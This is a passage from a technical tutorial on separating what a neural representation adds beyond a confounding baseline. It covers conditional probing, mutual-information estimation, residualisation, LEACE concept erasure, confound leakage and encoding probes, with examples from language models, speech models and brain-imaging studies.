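Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't say which family of probes is right, but the choice can determine whether there is any gain. Take the two fair coins again, where B is one coin, R is the other and the target is whether they differ. The conditional mutual information is 1 bit, but a linear probe on both coins does no better than guessing, so the gain is zero, while with a hidden layer the gain would be the full bit.

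Now suppose B contains both coins and R records whether they differ. R is a function of B, so the conditional mutual information is zero. A linear probe can't compute the answer from B but can copy it from R, so the gain is 1 bit. A probe with a hidden layer could compute the answer from B alone, so the gain would disappear.

A positive gain from a linear probe therefore has two possible explanations. The representation may contain information that the baseline lacks, or it may contain the same information in a form that a linear probe can use more easily. The difference may not matter to someone studying what a network has computed, but someone who wants to know whether the network used context should also try a more flexible probe on the baseline.

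### Part of speech across the layers

Hewitt and colleagues used the method to test whether part-of-speech probes do worse on deeper layers only because word identity is harder to recover there, a question the control-task experiments had left open. They tested five properties of English text: coarse part of speech (17 tags), fine part of speech, the grammatical relation between a word and its head, named entities, and the sentiment of a sentence. All the probes were linear, and the baseline was the network's own embedding layer.

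These are the results for ELMo's two contextual layers, in bits:

| Property | Separate comparison, layer 1 | Separate comparison, layer 2 | Conditional gain, layer 1 | Conditional gain, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
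| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For coarse part of speech, the first layer's lead shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02 once the probe has the embeddings, so about half of the apparent decline was a loss of information that the embeddings supply anyway. For grammatical relations, 0.13 bits of the 0.18-bit lead remain. For sentiment, the first layer's conditional gain is below its separate comparison, which is another small violation of the theory.

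RoBERTa has twelve contextual layers, so the pattern is easier to see. On coarse part of speech, the embedding layer alone leaves 0.34 bits of uncertainty. The other figures follow from the cross-entropies that Hewitt and colleagues report:

| Layer | Left by the layer alone | Left by the layer and embeddings | Separate comparison | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
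| 4 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

Between layers 4 and 12, the separate comparison falls by a fifth, while the conditional gain falls by only 3%. The part-of-speech information that RoBERTa derives from context remains available almost to the last layer, and the representation mainly loses information that the word itself would have provided.

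This doesn't happen with every property. For sentiment, the conditional gain falls from 0.19 bits at layer 7 to 0.08 at layer 12, about as steeply as it does in the separate comparison. Sentiment is therefore harder to read from the last layers, and the loss of information from the embeddings doesn't explain why.

### Conditioning on the layer below

When the embedding layer is the baseline for every layer, the gain at layer 8 includes everything that layers 1 to 7 contributed. To find out where information first appears, *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2022) uses the previous layer as the baseline instead. Each layer's gain is the accuracy of a probe given both that layer and the one below it, minus the accuracy of a probe given only the one below. A word's vector can gain information at each layer because the network mixes in the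 vectors of other words.

They trained probes on seven BERT models, each for a different language. One pair of tasks was to predict the part of speech of words that had their most frequent tag and of words that did not. The other pair was to find a word's head in the sentence (its "parent") and that head's own head (its "grandparent").

On average, the first three layers accounted for most of the total gain, with 76% on frequent tags, 77% on infrequent tags, 67% on parents and 61% on grandparents. Probes were usually most accurate on middle layers, but little of the information first appeared there. Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that the features most useful for these tasks are shallower than the tasks' names suggest.

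They also tested an explanation of Hewitt and colleagues' result, that deeper layers retain the infrequent tags in particular. With the embedding layer as the baseline, the gain on infrequent tags peaked earlier than the gain on frequent tags in four of the seven models, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The models also differed a lot. The two peaks were at layers 11 and 3 in Turkish, and at layers 6 and 11 in Swedish. The cause is unclear because the models differed in training data as well as language, but a curve from a single model is weak evidence about language models in general.

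Conditioning made little difference when the baseline was the previous layer. Subtracting the previous layer's accuracy instead changed each layer's share of the gain by only 4 to 6 percentage points on average. That is plausible for a transformer, because each layer adds to a running vector and so discards little in one step. Small losses can still add up over twelve layers, as they did in RoBERTa.

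### Adding the baseline to the representation

The increment can also be measured by adding the baseline to a probe on the representation. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, did this with string probability, the probability that a language model assigns to a sentence. Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable, but a sentence with an error can be more probable than a correct one with an odd meaning. Wang and colleagues asked whether models represent grammaticality as something distinct from probability.

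Wang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of six open models to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. On three English benchmarks of human grammaticality judgments, the probes did better than string probability. When the researchers added string probability as a feature, the probes did not consistently improve.

On its own, this result shows that probability adds little to the activations, which is not the same as the activations adding something to probability. But the two increments are related. Each starts from one set of features and ends at the same joint score, so

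(gain from adding R to B) − (gain from adding B to R) = score of R − score of B

If a probe given both R and B does no better than one given R alone, the conditional gain equals the difference between the scores for R alone and B alone. If that holds here, the probes' lead over string probability also estimates what the activations add to string probability.

Probability adds little, probably because the activations already contain much of it. A linear regression on the last token's activations predicted string probability with an R-squared of 0.51 to 0.68, depending on the model. One weakness of the test is that the joint probe learned its weight for probability from randomly corrupted sentences, and that weight may not suit the subtler errors in the benchmarks. A joint probe that penalises large weights may also give probability too little weight, because it is one feature among thousands.

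The reverse increment measures what each RoBERTa layer has lost from the embeddings. Adding the embeddings to layer 4 removes 0.008 bits of uncertainty about part of speech, and adding them to layer 12 removes 0.045 bits.

### Estimating conditional mutual information directly

Some researchers would rather avoid choosing a predictive family and estimate mutual information itself. By the chain rule, I(R;Y|B) = I(B,R;Y) − I(B;Y), so any estimator of ordinary mutual information can produce a conditional estimate by subtraction. There are three main kinds:

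- Nearest-neighbour estimators infer how densely the data are packed from the distances between neighbouring points.
- Variational estimators train a neural network to tell real pairs of X and Y from shuffled ones. The easier this is, the more information the two share.
- Generative estimators model the distributions of the data, for example with diffusion models, and compare the joint distribution with the separate ones.

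Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared nearest-neighbour, variational and generative estimators on data with known mutual information, and none was best in every setting. Nearest-neighbour estimators beat variational ones in low dimensions with a fraction of the computation, but computing distances between raw images took too much computation. Variational estimators worked with few samples and many dimensions when the mutual information was low, but failed when it was high. Generative estimators could handle high mutual information, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate when they had too little.

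*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) found that the accuracy of an estimate depends less on how many dimensions are measured than on how many relate the two variables. In one simulation, X and Y each had 500 dimensions but shared 4 bits through only 10 hidden ones, and a variational estimator recovered nearly all of that information from 256 samples. When the same 4 bits were spread over 100 or 500 hidden dimensions, the estimates were still far too low with around 100,000 samples.

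Because neural estimators fail without any visible sign, Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller subsets of the data. If the estimates change in a straight line as the subsets shrink, the researcher can extrapolate to unlimited data. Otherwise, the researcher should report that estimation failed.

Both studies tested ordinary mutual information. Conditional mutual information is harder to estimate because it is the difference between two estimates, one for the pair (B, R) and one for B alone. The pair has many more dimensions than B, so there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel, and the difference is often small. Abdelaleem and colleagues' method estimated 3.13 bits for pairs of noisy digit images that share about 3.3 bits, which is a good result from 16,384 samples. But an error of 0.2 bits is as large as ELMo's entire conditional gain for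 part of speech.

Another option is to simplify the activations first. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compress groups of activations into a small set of discrete codes, then computed mutual information between codes by counting how often they occurred together. Compression discards information, and the number of codes limits how much remains, so they interpret only differences in mutual information within an experiment, not its absolute size.

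The same method would give a conservative estimate of a conditional gain, since a code computed from R can't be more informative than R. But the estimate could be far too low, because the codes are trained to reconstruct the activations. They mostly capture whatever varies most, and may miss a property like the difference between nouns and verbs, which accounts for very little of the variation.

Probes can sometimes provide a lower bound on conditional mutual information, as they do for ordinary mutual information. If B takes only a few values, a researcher can compute H(Y|B) almost exactly by counting, then subtract the joint probe's expected cross-entropy to get the bound. If both terms come from probes, the difference is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

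### Tool calls and their order

Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, combined a conditional gain with several other controls. They studied Qwen3-32B, an open language model, as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. The agent often needs the output of one tool call for a later one. It might look up a customer's ID and then use it to fetch an order. They asked whether a linear probe could tell from the activations at two calls whether the later one depended on the earlier one.

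The second call in a pair counted as dependent on the first if at least four consecutive characters of the first call's output reappeared in its arguments. This gave 286 dependent pairs out of 1,129, from 105 conversations. The obvious confound is the sequence of the calls, because the agent tends to look up a user, then look up an order, then change that order. The baseline therefore had five features describing the positions of the two calls and the number of calls in the conversation.

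| Input to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.792 |
| Position, nonlinear probe | 0.781 |
| Position and tool names | 0.823 |
| Position, tool names and text overlap | 0.830 |
| Untrained network | 0.755 |
| Untrained network and position | 0.738 |
| Trained network | 0.869 |
| Trained network and position | 0.869 |

The conditional gain over position is 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.13). The other rows each address a different objection to this result.

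A nonlinear probe on position does no better than a linear one, so putting position in a more convenient form would seem to add little. This weakens the objection that the activations might only present position in such a form, like the representation that records whether two coins differ.

A gain need not come from anything the network learned. A network with random weights also transforms its input in complicated ways, and some of the results may happen to be useful to the probe. Here, the untrained network reached 0.755, but once the probe had the positions, adding the untrained activations lowered the probe's score by 0.05.

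In theory, extra inputs can't hurt the best predictor, so this drop must come from fitting or scoring the probe. The activations supply 10,240 features for only 1,129 pairs, which makes overfitting likely. Sun and Kazakov add the drop to the trained network's gain and attribute the total, 0.13, to training. That total is hard to interpret because part of it is the harm from useless features. It is safer to attribute the trained network's gain of 0.08 to training, though this may be an underestimate if its probe also overfit.

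A baseline that repeated the text matching used to produce the labels would score 1, so the text-overlap baseline is not the surface-form ceiling that Sun and Kazakov call it. The activations beat it by 0.04, which shows that they make dependencies easier to predict than its 36 features do, but not that they contain information absent from the text.

Sun and Kazakov also relabelled the pairs with a stricter rule, which required a whole ID to pass from one call to the other, and the gain over position rose to 0.29. This number warrants some caution because their appendix counts 414 dependencies under the original rule, but the main text counts 286.

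The advantage was larger for indirect dependencies, where one call feeds another through a third. On these, the activations scored 0.986 and position scored 0.823. On other sets of tasks, the advantage was 0.16 where order predicted dependencies similarly poorly, 0.06 where it predicted them better, and about zero where the model planned all its calls at once.

### Decodable and used

None of these controls shows that the agent relies on the information. A probe measures what a linear classifier could extract from the activations, but the rest of the network may extract something else or nothing at all. This limitation applies to conditional gains as well as raw scores.

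Hewitt accepts this but still thinks the measurement is useful. Developers adapt the same network to many tasks, and a property that doesn't affect its original predictions may matter after further training or when another system uses its middle layers. On this view, it is worth knowing which properties are easy to extract, for its own sake. That is reasonable for someone deciding what to build on a network, but less helpful to someone who wants to explain why the network gave a particular answer.

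An explanation of that kind requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, the researcher removes a property from the activations, runs the rest of the network on the altered version, and measures how much the predictions change. If they change more than they do after a random alteration of the same size, the network was probably using something the researcher removed. But if the property is correlated with a confound, removing one will usually remove part of the other. To show that the network uses what the representation adds to the baseline, the intervention would have to leave the baseline's information intact.

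Sun and Kazakov made two kinds of intervention. In the first, they altered a tool's output during a conversation. Changing an ID barely affected the dependencies that the probe predicted, while replacing the whole output with an empty one changed them substantially. They conclude that the probe tracks the structure of the calls rather than the particular values. The contrast is suggestive, but a later call would have used only 32 of the 120 changed IDs, and emptying the output is a much bigger disruption than changing an ID.

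In the second, they found 80 pairs of conversations that began with the same sequence of tools but differed in one dependency, and copied the activations at the earlier call from one conversation (the donor) into the other. At layer 57 of 64, this moved the probe's prediction at the later call slightly towards the donor in 87.5% of pairs. At layer 41, the average shift was away from the donor. The agent's next tool call never changed, either in Qwen or when they repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B.

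The information therefore travels forward through the network, at least from some layers, but there is no evidence that it guides the agent's choices. The experiment doesn't rule that out either, because the original conversation was still in the model's input, and the model could have recomputed the dependency from activations that the experiment did not modify.

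## Removing the confound before probing

Another approach is to remove the confound before probing, whereas conditional probing leaves it in the representation and subtracts its contribution at the end. We alter R until B can no longer be predicted from it, then fit an ordinary probe. If the removal works, whatever the probe finds can't be due to the part of the confound that B measures.

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, make this case for brain decoding, which predicts what people are seeing, or one of their traits, from brain scans. The scans take the place of activations, and the statistics are the same. They object to giving the decoder the confound as an extra predictor, because this can only raise the score and doesn't show which predictor was responsible. *Confounds in neuroimaging* calls the practice counterproductive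 because confounds contain exactly the information the decoder isn't supposed to use. Both objections apply to a joint score reported by itself, but not to the conditional gain.

The case for removal also has an exact form. Let R′ be the altered representation, and suppose it is completely independent of B. The chain rule can split the information that R′ carries about B and Y together in either order:

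I(R′;B) + I(R′;Y|B) = I(R′;Y) + I(R′;B|Y)

The first term is zero, so

I(R′;Y|B) = I(R′;Y) + I(R′;B|Y)

The last term can't be negative, so the information in R′ alone can't exceed what R′ adds to the baseline. R′ is computed from R and perhaps B, so it can't add more than R does. A score reliably above chance therefore shows that the representation adds something, but the representation can also add information when the score is at chance. In the earlier example of the two fair coins, there is nothing to remove and R alone scores at chance, yet R adds a full bit to the baseline.

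Complete independence is hard to achieve. Most researchers settle for removing what a regression can predict.

### Partial and semipartial correlation

To residualise a representation, a researcher fits a regression that predicts each activation from B and subtracts the prediction. The remainder, called the residual, is uncorrelated with B in the data used for the fit. The same procedure works on the target.

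The semipartial correlation is the correlation between Y and the residual of R. The partial correlation is the correlation between the residual of Y and the residual of R. When R and B are single numbers, both follow from the three ordinary correlations:

semipartial = (r_RY − r_BY r_RB) / √(1 − r_RB²)

partial = (r_RY − r_BY r_RB) / √((1 − r_RB²)(1 − r_BY²))

Suppose R and B correlate 0.6 and 0.7 with the target, respectively, and 0.8 with each other. The numerator is 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.04, so R's overlap with B accounts for nearly all of R's correlation with the target. The semipartial correlation is 0.04 / 0.6 = 0.067, and the partial correlation is 0.04 / 0.428 = 0.093.

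The squared semipartial correlation, 0.0044, equals the conditional gain in R-squared, since a regression on B alone reaches 0.49 and one on B and R reaches 0.4944. The squared partial correlation, 0.0087, is that gain as a share of the 0.51 of variance that B leaves unexplained. Comparing separate regressions on R and B would instead give 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13.

This agreement follows from the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. In a least-squares regression of Y on B and R, the weights on R are the same as in a regression of the residual of Y on the residual of R, for any number of activations and baseline features. For linear regression, removing the confound first is therefore equivalent to including it as a predictor.

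It does matter which variable the researcher residualises. With all three variables scaled to a variance of 1, the example gives:

| Regression | Weight on R | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Y on B and R | 0.111 | 0.4944 |
| Residual of Y on residual of R | 0.111 | 0.0087 |
| Y on residual of R | 0.111 | 0.0044 |
| Residual of Y on R | 0.040 | 0.0031 |

Residualising only the target Y makes the weight on R too small. The baseline B predicts 64% of the variance in R, and that part stays in R although nothing in the residual of Y corresponds to it. The regression has to use one weight for that part and the rest of R, so the weight shrinks to 36% of its proper size. The more of R's variance B predicts, the more the weight shrinks.

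All of these choices occur in practice. Pervaiz, Vidaurre and colleagues (2020), in *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI*, list three ways to treat the brain data (leave the confound in, remove it from the whole dataset, or remove it within each fold) and two ways to treat the target. In probing, the target is usually a label. A residualised label is no longer a category that a classifier can predict, so residualising the representation is easier.

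The theorem covers least squares without a penalty, but probes on thousands of activations usually penalise large weights. The equality still holds with a ridge penalty (on the sum of squared weights) if the penalty excludes the baseline's weights. The theorem has no exact equivalent for logistic regression.

Oota, Pahwa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Brain Encoding Models for Multi-Modal Stimuli*, used residuals to study models that process both video and sound. They fitted a linear map from a video-only model's vectors to those of a combined model and subtracted the map's predictions from the combined model's vectors. They used the remainder to predict the brain activity of six people scanned while watching films, and did the same with speech-only models. For ImageBind, which has separate encoders for video and sound, only removing video features reduced the match with brain activity.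 For TVLT, which has a joint encoder, removing either kind reduced it. Some of the match remained in visual and language regions, which Oota and colleagues attribute to information beyond the single-sense models.

That conclusion depends on the linear map removing everything the video-only vectors could explain. For example, if an activation equals the square of a baseline feature, a linear regression on that feature may remove little of it, and even a linear probe can use what is left. Categorical baselines with a separate indicator for each value, like one-hot word identity, avoid this problem because a linear regression on them subtracts each category's exact mean.

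### Linear concept erasure

Residualising requires the value of B for every example, including new ones. Concept erasure instead transforms R in the same fixed way for every example. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) call a representation linearly guarded if no linear predictor of the confound does better than a constant guess under any convex loss, including cross-entropy and squared error. They prove that, for a categorical confound, this is true exactly when the representation has the same mean for every value of the confound, or equivalently, when every activation has zero covariance with it.

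An eraser therefore only has to equalise the means. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does this with the smallest average squared change that any linear map plus a constant can achieve:

LEACE(R) = R − W⁺PW(R − E[R])

Read from right to left, the formula first centres the activations. W then whitens them, rescaling and mixing them so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P keeps only the directions that covary with the confound, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Subtracting the result from R removes the covariance with the confound. This removes at most k − 1 directions for a confound with k values, so at most one for a confound with two values.

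Earlier methods removed more dimensions than LEACE. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the directions it uses, removed 360 and still left the tags more predictable than chance. The extra deletions matter because a later drop in a probe's score may come from losing unrelated information.

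Erasure and residualising can also give very different results. In the correlation example, R is a single number, so LEACE would have to replace it with a constant, while residualising leaves 36% of its variance. Belrose and colleagues show that when the confound is known for every example, the smallest sufficient edit leaves the ordinary regression residual plus a constant. Without those labels, erasure has to discard whole directions, including any other information they contain.

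A nonlinear probe can recover B even when the mean activation is the same for every value of B. For example, an activation might always be 0 when B is 0, and be +1 or −1 equally often when B is 1. Its mean is 0 in both cases, so LEACE leaves it unchanged, but its absolute value equals B. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can block every nonlinear predictor while preserving the rest of the representation, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

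The linear guarantee applies only to the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the squared error on new data grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples.

### What erasure does to a correlated target

He and colleagues also found a conflict between hiding the confound and preserving the target, which more data won't resolve. Their example is a hospital that shares vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube. In probing terms, the collapsed lung is the target and the tube is the confound. The two are strongly associated. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without.

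Suppose a linear score separates collapsed from healthy lungs equally well with and without a tube. Its average is higher in the tube group only because more of those lungs have collapsed. Linear guardedness requires equal averages, so erasure has to shift the groups' scores until the averages match. Collapsed lungs with a tube then score only a little higher than healthy lungs without one.

He and colleagues give a formula for the drop in AUROC when scores are normally distributed with equal spread. If the AUROC is 0.90 within each group, it falls to about 0.62 for comparisons between collapsed lungs with a tube and healthy lungs without one. Comparisons between collapsed lungs without a tube and healthy lungs with one get easier, but very few healthy lungs have a tube.

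After He and colleagues erased tube status with LEACE, attackers could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues prove that when target and confound are associated, any linear score that is informative about the target and has the same average for every value of the confound must still be linked to the confound among examples with the same target. A similar result for full independence means that the last term in the equation above, I(R′;B|Y), is positive whenever R′ is informative about the target. A probe on a perfectly cleaned representation therefore always understates, in bits, what that representation adds to a correlated baseline.

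Belrose and colleagues' experiment on biographies shows the same tension. They erased gender from BERT's vectors and compared how often a classifier correctly recognised men and women in the same profession. The average gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, though no linear classifier could predict gender from those vectors across all professions.

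He et al. address this by erasing only the differences within each diagnosis, which recovers most of the lost accuracy on the target. This suits data sharing, but it deliberately leaves the confound predictable through the target. In a probing experiment, it is simpler to include B as an input alongside the residualised activations, so that the probe can undo the shift. For a linear probe, though, B and the residual of R are together equivalent to B and R, so this is conditional probing with an extra step.

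### Why removal can push scores below chance

Snoek and colleagues tested several ways of controlling for a confound when predicting sex from brain scans of 122 women and 95 men. The confound was brain size, which by itself predicted sex with an F1 score of about 0.8 (F1 is an alternative to accuracy, with chance at 0.5 here).

They first discarded participants until brain size was no longer significantly correlated with sex. This removed 40 to 46% of the sample, yet the decoder's score often went up. The discarded participants tended to be close to the decoder's boundary or on the wrong side of it. In a simulation they chose because it showed the effect clearly, the decoder misclassified 75% of the discarded examples and 20% of the others. They conclude that this kind of subsampling inflates the score.

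Next they regressed brain size out of the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test folds. Scores dropped below chance, in some cases significantly. The direction of this error is surprising, because using test data during preparation usually inflates scores.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the confound is identical to the target. Regressing it out over the whole dataset gives each activation the same mean in both classes. If we hold out one positive example whose value is above that mean, the remaining positives average slightly less than the negatives, so a simple probe learns to label low values positive and labels the held-out example negative. If the example's value is below the mean, the remaining positives average slightly more than the negatives, and the probe is wrong again. The same effect occurs, less strongly, when the confound is only correlated with the target.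 Snoek and colleagues found that the effect grows with that correlation and with the number of features.

Cross-validated confound regression removed the negative bias in both the simulations and the brain data. In each fold, the researcher regresses R on B using only the training examples, then uses the estimated weights to residualise both the training and the test examples. The journal version of the study (2019) concludes that, of the methods tested, only this one appears to control for confounds appropriately.

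More, Eickhoff and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, using scans of brain activity at rest. They trained linear models to predict the sex of 377 people and tested them on 54 others. Both kinds of regression lowered the scores, but whole-dataset regression brought them close to chance, and the fold-wise estimates were closer to the results on the 54 others.

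When More and colleagues applied the training regression to the new people, the residuals still correlated with brain size. They argue that this can't have driven the predictions because the model learned from data without the confound. But the model's output is a weighted sum of those residuals, so it may also correlate with brain size, even if the model never learned to exploit it.

### How removal can add the confound

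Regressing out the confound can be unsafe for nonlinear probes even when the regression is fitted on training folds. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) fitted it this way in *Confound-leakage* and found that linear removal can put confound information into the features in a form that nonlinear models exploit.

One of their simulations has a confound that is either 0 or 1. The target is the confound plus random noise, and a single feature has a different distribution for each value of the confound. The feature is therefore linked to the target only through the confound, so proper removal should reduce the R-squared of predictions from it to zero. Instead, a small decision tree's R-squared rose from 0.29 before removal to 0.42 after.

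The shapes of the two distributions explain the increase. For one value of the confound, the feature has a single narrow peak, and for the other it has two separate peaks. The regression subtracts each group's mean, which moves the narrow peak into the gap between the other two. A linear model can no longer tell the groups apart, but a tree can separate middle values from those at the edges, and the groups now overlap less than before. The confound's correlation with the target was 0.71, so knowing the confound perfectly would give an R-squared of 0.50. The tree recovered most of that from the feature after the regression had supposedly removed the confound.

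Features with few distinct values leak in another way. Suppose a feature is 1 for 50% of examples in one confound group and for 52% in the other. Subtracting each group's mean turns the values into −0.50 and 0.50 in the first group and −0.52 and 0.48 in the second. The groups' values differ by only 0.02, but a decision tree can now identify the group of every example. Sparse features like those that Bondielli and colleagues computed from Llama seem especially vulnerable because they are exactly zero for most words, and residualising would turn each zero into a number specific to its confound group.

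In the same paper's clinical example, Hamdan and colleagues used 6,016 measurements of speech to distinguish people with ADHD from controls in a sample of 126. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached an AUROC of 0.71. After they removed age, sex, education and a depression score as confounds, the AUROC rose to 0.86. Removing a confound can legitimately raise a score by reducing noise, so they shuffled each speech feature among the participants, which destroys any real link to ADHD. When they then removed only the depression score from the shuffled features, the forest still reached 0.84. Most of its apparent skill therefore didn't require any information about how the participants spoke.

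Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) describe running into this problem in their own research in *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*. They tried to predict 66 measures of executive function (abilities such as planning and switching between tasks) from the speech of 231 healthy adults, after removing the confounds of sex, age and education. Only two measures, both completion times on the Trail Making Test, had an R-squared above 0.1. Earlier research gave good reasons to expect a link between that test and speech, and the paper includes the interpretation they would have published. But the predictions were worse when they left the confounds in, which made them suspicious.

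They then repeated the analysis on shuffled features. For the first part of the test, the real features gave an R-squared of 0.26, but a fifth of the shuffled datasets did at least as well. For the second part, the real features gave 0.21, and fewer than 2% of the shuffled datasets matched it, so speech may contribute something to that part.

### Checks on a residual probe

A rise in the score after confound removal is the easiest warning sign of leakage, and Hamdan and colleagues recommend always comparing results with and without removal. If the score rises, the next step is to shuffle the features and repeat the removal. A score well above chance on shuffled features is strong evidence of leakage, but a score at chance doesn't rule it out. In the simulation with the peaks, ordinary shuffling gave an R-squared of about zero because it mixed the two distributions, and only shuffling within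 each confound group revealed the leakage.

Another precaution is to match the removal method to the probe. Hamdan and colleagues found no leakage with linear models, so linear removal followed by a linear probe is the safest pairing. With a nonlinear probe, the natural choice is to remove the confound with a more flexible regression. When Kuhles and colleagues used a random forest instead of a linear regression to remove the confounds, R-squared fell from 0.26 to 0.06 for one test time and from 0.21 to −0.17 for the other.

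Some of that drop may be an artefact, because a random forest fits its training examples very closely and so removes more from them than from the test examples. Predicting each training example with a model that hasn't seen it would avoid this. Even a better regression can't fix every leak. In Hamdan and colleagues' simulation, the confound had only two values, so the linear regression already subtracted the exact group means, and no regression could have predicted the feature better. The leak came from the shapes of the distributions, which subtracting a prediction doesn't change.

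Comparison with a joint model addresses this more directly. Any information that leaks from B into the features is already in B, so it shouldn't improve a sufficiently flexible probe that also receives B. In the simulation, the confound alone would reach an R-squared of 0.50, and the feature would add nothing.

In the ADHD study, the baseline depression score had a correlation of 0.61 with the diagnosis. If depression scores were normally distributed with equal spread in two equally large groups, that correlation would give an AUROC of about 0.86, the same as the random forest achieved after the confound was removed. Real depression scores are unlikely to fit those assumptions exactly, but the classifier that was meant to ignore depression may have predicted the diagnosis no better than a depression questionnaire.

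A joint probe on thousands of activations can overfit, as it probably did in Sun and Kazakov's experiment. A simpler version trains the probe on the unaltered representation, collects its predictions for held-out examples, and tests whether they improve a regression that already includes B. The second regression needs only one extra feature, so it is unlikely to overfit. But the probe is trained without B, so it may mostly recover the confound and miss whatever else the representation could add.

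## Predicting the representation from the target and the confound

All of these methods predict the target. An encoding probe reverses the regression and predicts the representation from the target and the baseline. The researcher then refits it without the target, and again without the baseline, to see how much worse it predicts the representation each time. Neuroscientists have long used such regressions to predict brain activity from features of what people see or hear. They call a probe that predicts the target from the representation a decoder.

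The target's contribution is the R-squared that the reconstruction loses without it:

contribution of Y = R²(B, Y → R) − R²(B → R)

Here R² covers all the activations together, so activations that vary more affect it more. Some researchers report the unexplained variance, 1 − R², which rises by as much as R² falls when they leave out the target.

In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) recommend predicting the representation from the features when comparing sets of features. If two properties are equally easy to decode, the one that explains more of the variance in the activations is probably closer to what the network represents. The properties' contributions are also shares of the same total variance, whereas accuracies for identifying speakers and speech sounds have no common scale.

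### Explaining variance and predicting the target

How much of the representation's variance the target explains is a different question from how well the representation predicts the target. Suppose the target is a single number and both regressions are linear. The activations can be split into uncorrelated directions (their principal components), where direction i has variance λᵢ and correlation ρᵢ with the target. Then

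R² for predicting Y from R = Σ ρᵢ²

R² for predicting R from Y = Σ λᵢρᵢ² / Σ λᵢ

An ordinary probe can make full use of a direction no matter how little it varies, while an encoding probe weights each direction by its variance. If a representation has 768 directions of equal variance and one of them equals the target, an ordinary probe gets an R-squared of 1 and an encoding probe gets 0.0013.

The same reasoning applies to the residuals of R and Y after regressing each on the baseline. With linear regressions and unlimited data, the target's contribution is therefore zero exactly when the conditional gain is zero. Both directions show whether R and Y are related beyond the baseline, but they measure the size of the effect differently.

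When data is limited, predicting the activations from the features is less likely to overfit than predicting in the other direction, because there are usually far fewer features than activations and so the model has fewer inputs.

### Speakers and speech sounds

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues applied encoding probes to BERT and to wav2vec2, a model that learns from recorded speech without transcripts. They also studied two versions of wav2vec2 with further training, one for transcribing speech and one for recognising speakers. The data came from English audiobooks, with about 230,000 short frames of sound for the speech models and 180,000 pieces of words for BERT. There were five sets of features:

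- Acoustics: 25 measurements of the sound, such as pitch and loudness.
- Phonetics: the probability of each speech sound at that moment.
- Speaker: a one-hot vector for the person reading.
- Syntax: the word's part of speech and grammatical relation, its depth in the sentence's syntax tree, the depth of the whole tree, the word's position and the sentence's length.
- Lexicon: the word's fastText vector, with 100 dimensions.

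They used ridge regression, choosing the strength of the penalty by cross-validation and refitting the model for every combination of features.

Ordinary probes on the original wav2vec2 identified speakers with 94.5% class-averaged accuracy at the best layer and speech sounds with 70.3%. The ranking was reversed in Shen and colleagues' encoding probe, where removing phonetics increased unexplained variance more than removing speaker identity did. At every layer, removing acoustics also had a larger effect than removing speaker identity.

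In the last four layers of the version trained to recognise speakers, all the features together explained most of the variance, but without speaker identity they explained almost none. An ordinary probe could still recognise speech sounds from the top layers more accurately than the majority baseline.

This result may not generalise to new voices. Shen and colleagues trained that version on the same 100-hour collection they used for the probes. Another speaker-recognition model, trained on different recordings, gave results similar to those of the original wav2vec2. They suggest the difference could come from the unfamiliar data or from how the model was trained.

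The acoustic features also do little to control for the sound of a voice. A linear classifier using them identified the speaker only 6.1% of the time, compared with 0.4% for always guessing the most common speaker. Each measurement covers about 20 milliseconds, which reveals little about how someone sounds over a whole sentence. Some of the effect attributed to speaker identity may therefore come from vocal qualities that a better acoustic baseline would capture.

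### Syntax and words

For BERT and both speech models in the second case study (the original wav2vec2 and the transcription version), removing the lexicon raised unexplained variance more than removing syntax did. Removing syntax always raised it too. Both effects were larger in BERT than in the speech models. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models encode syntactic information beyond what lexical features can explain.

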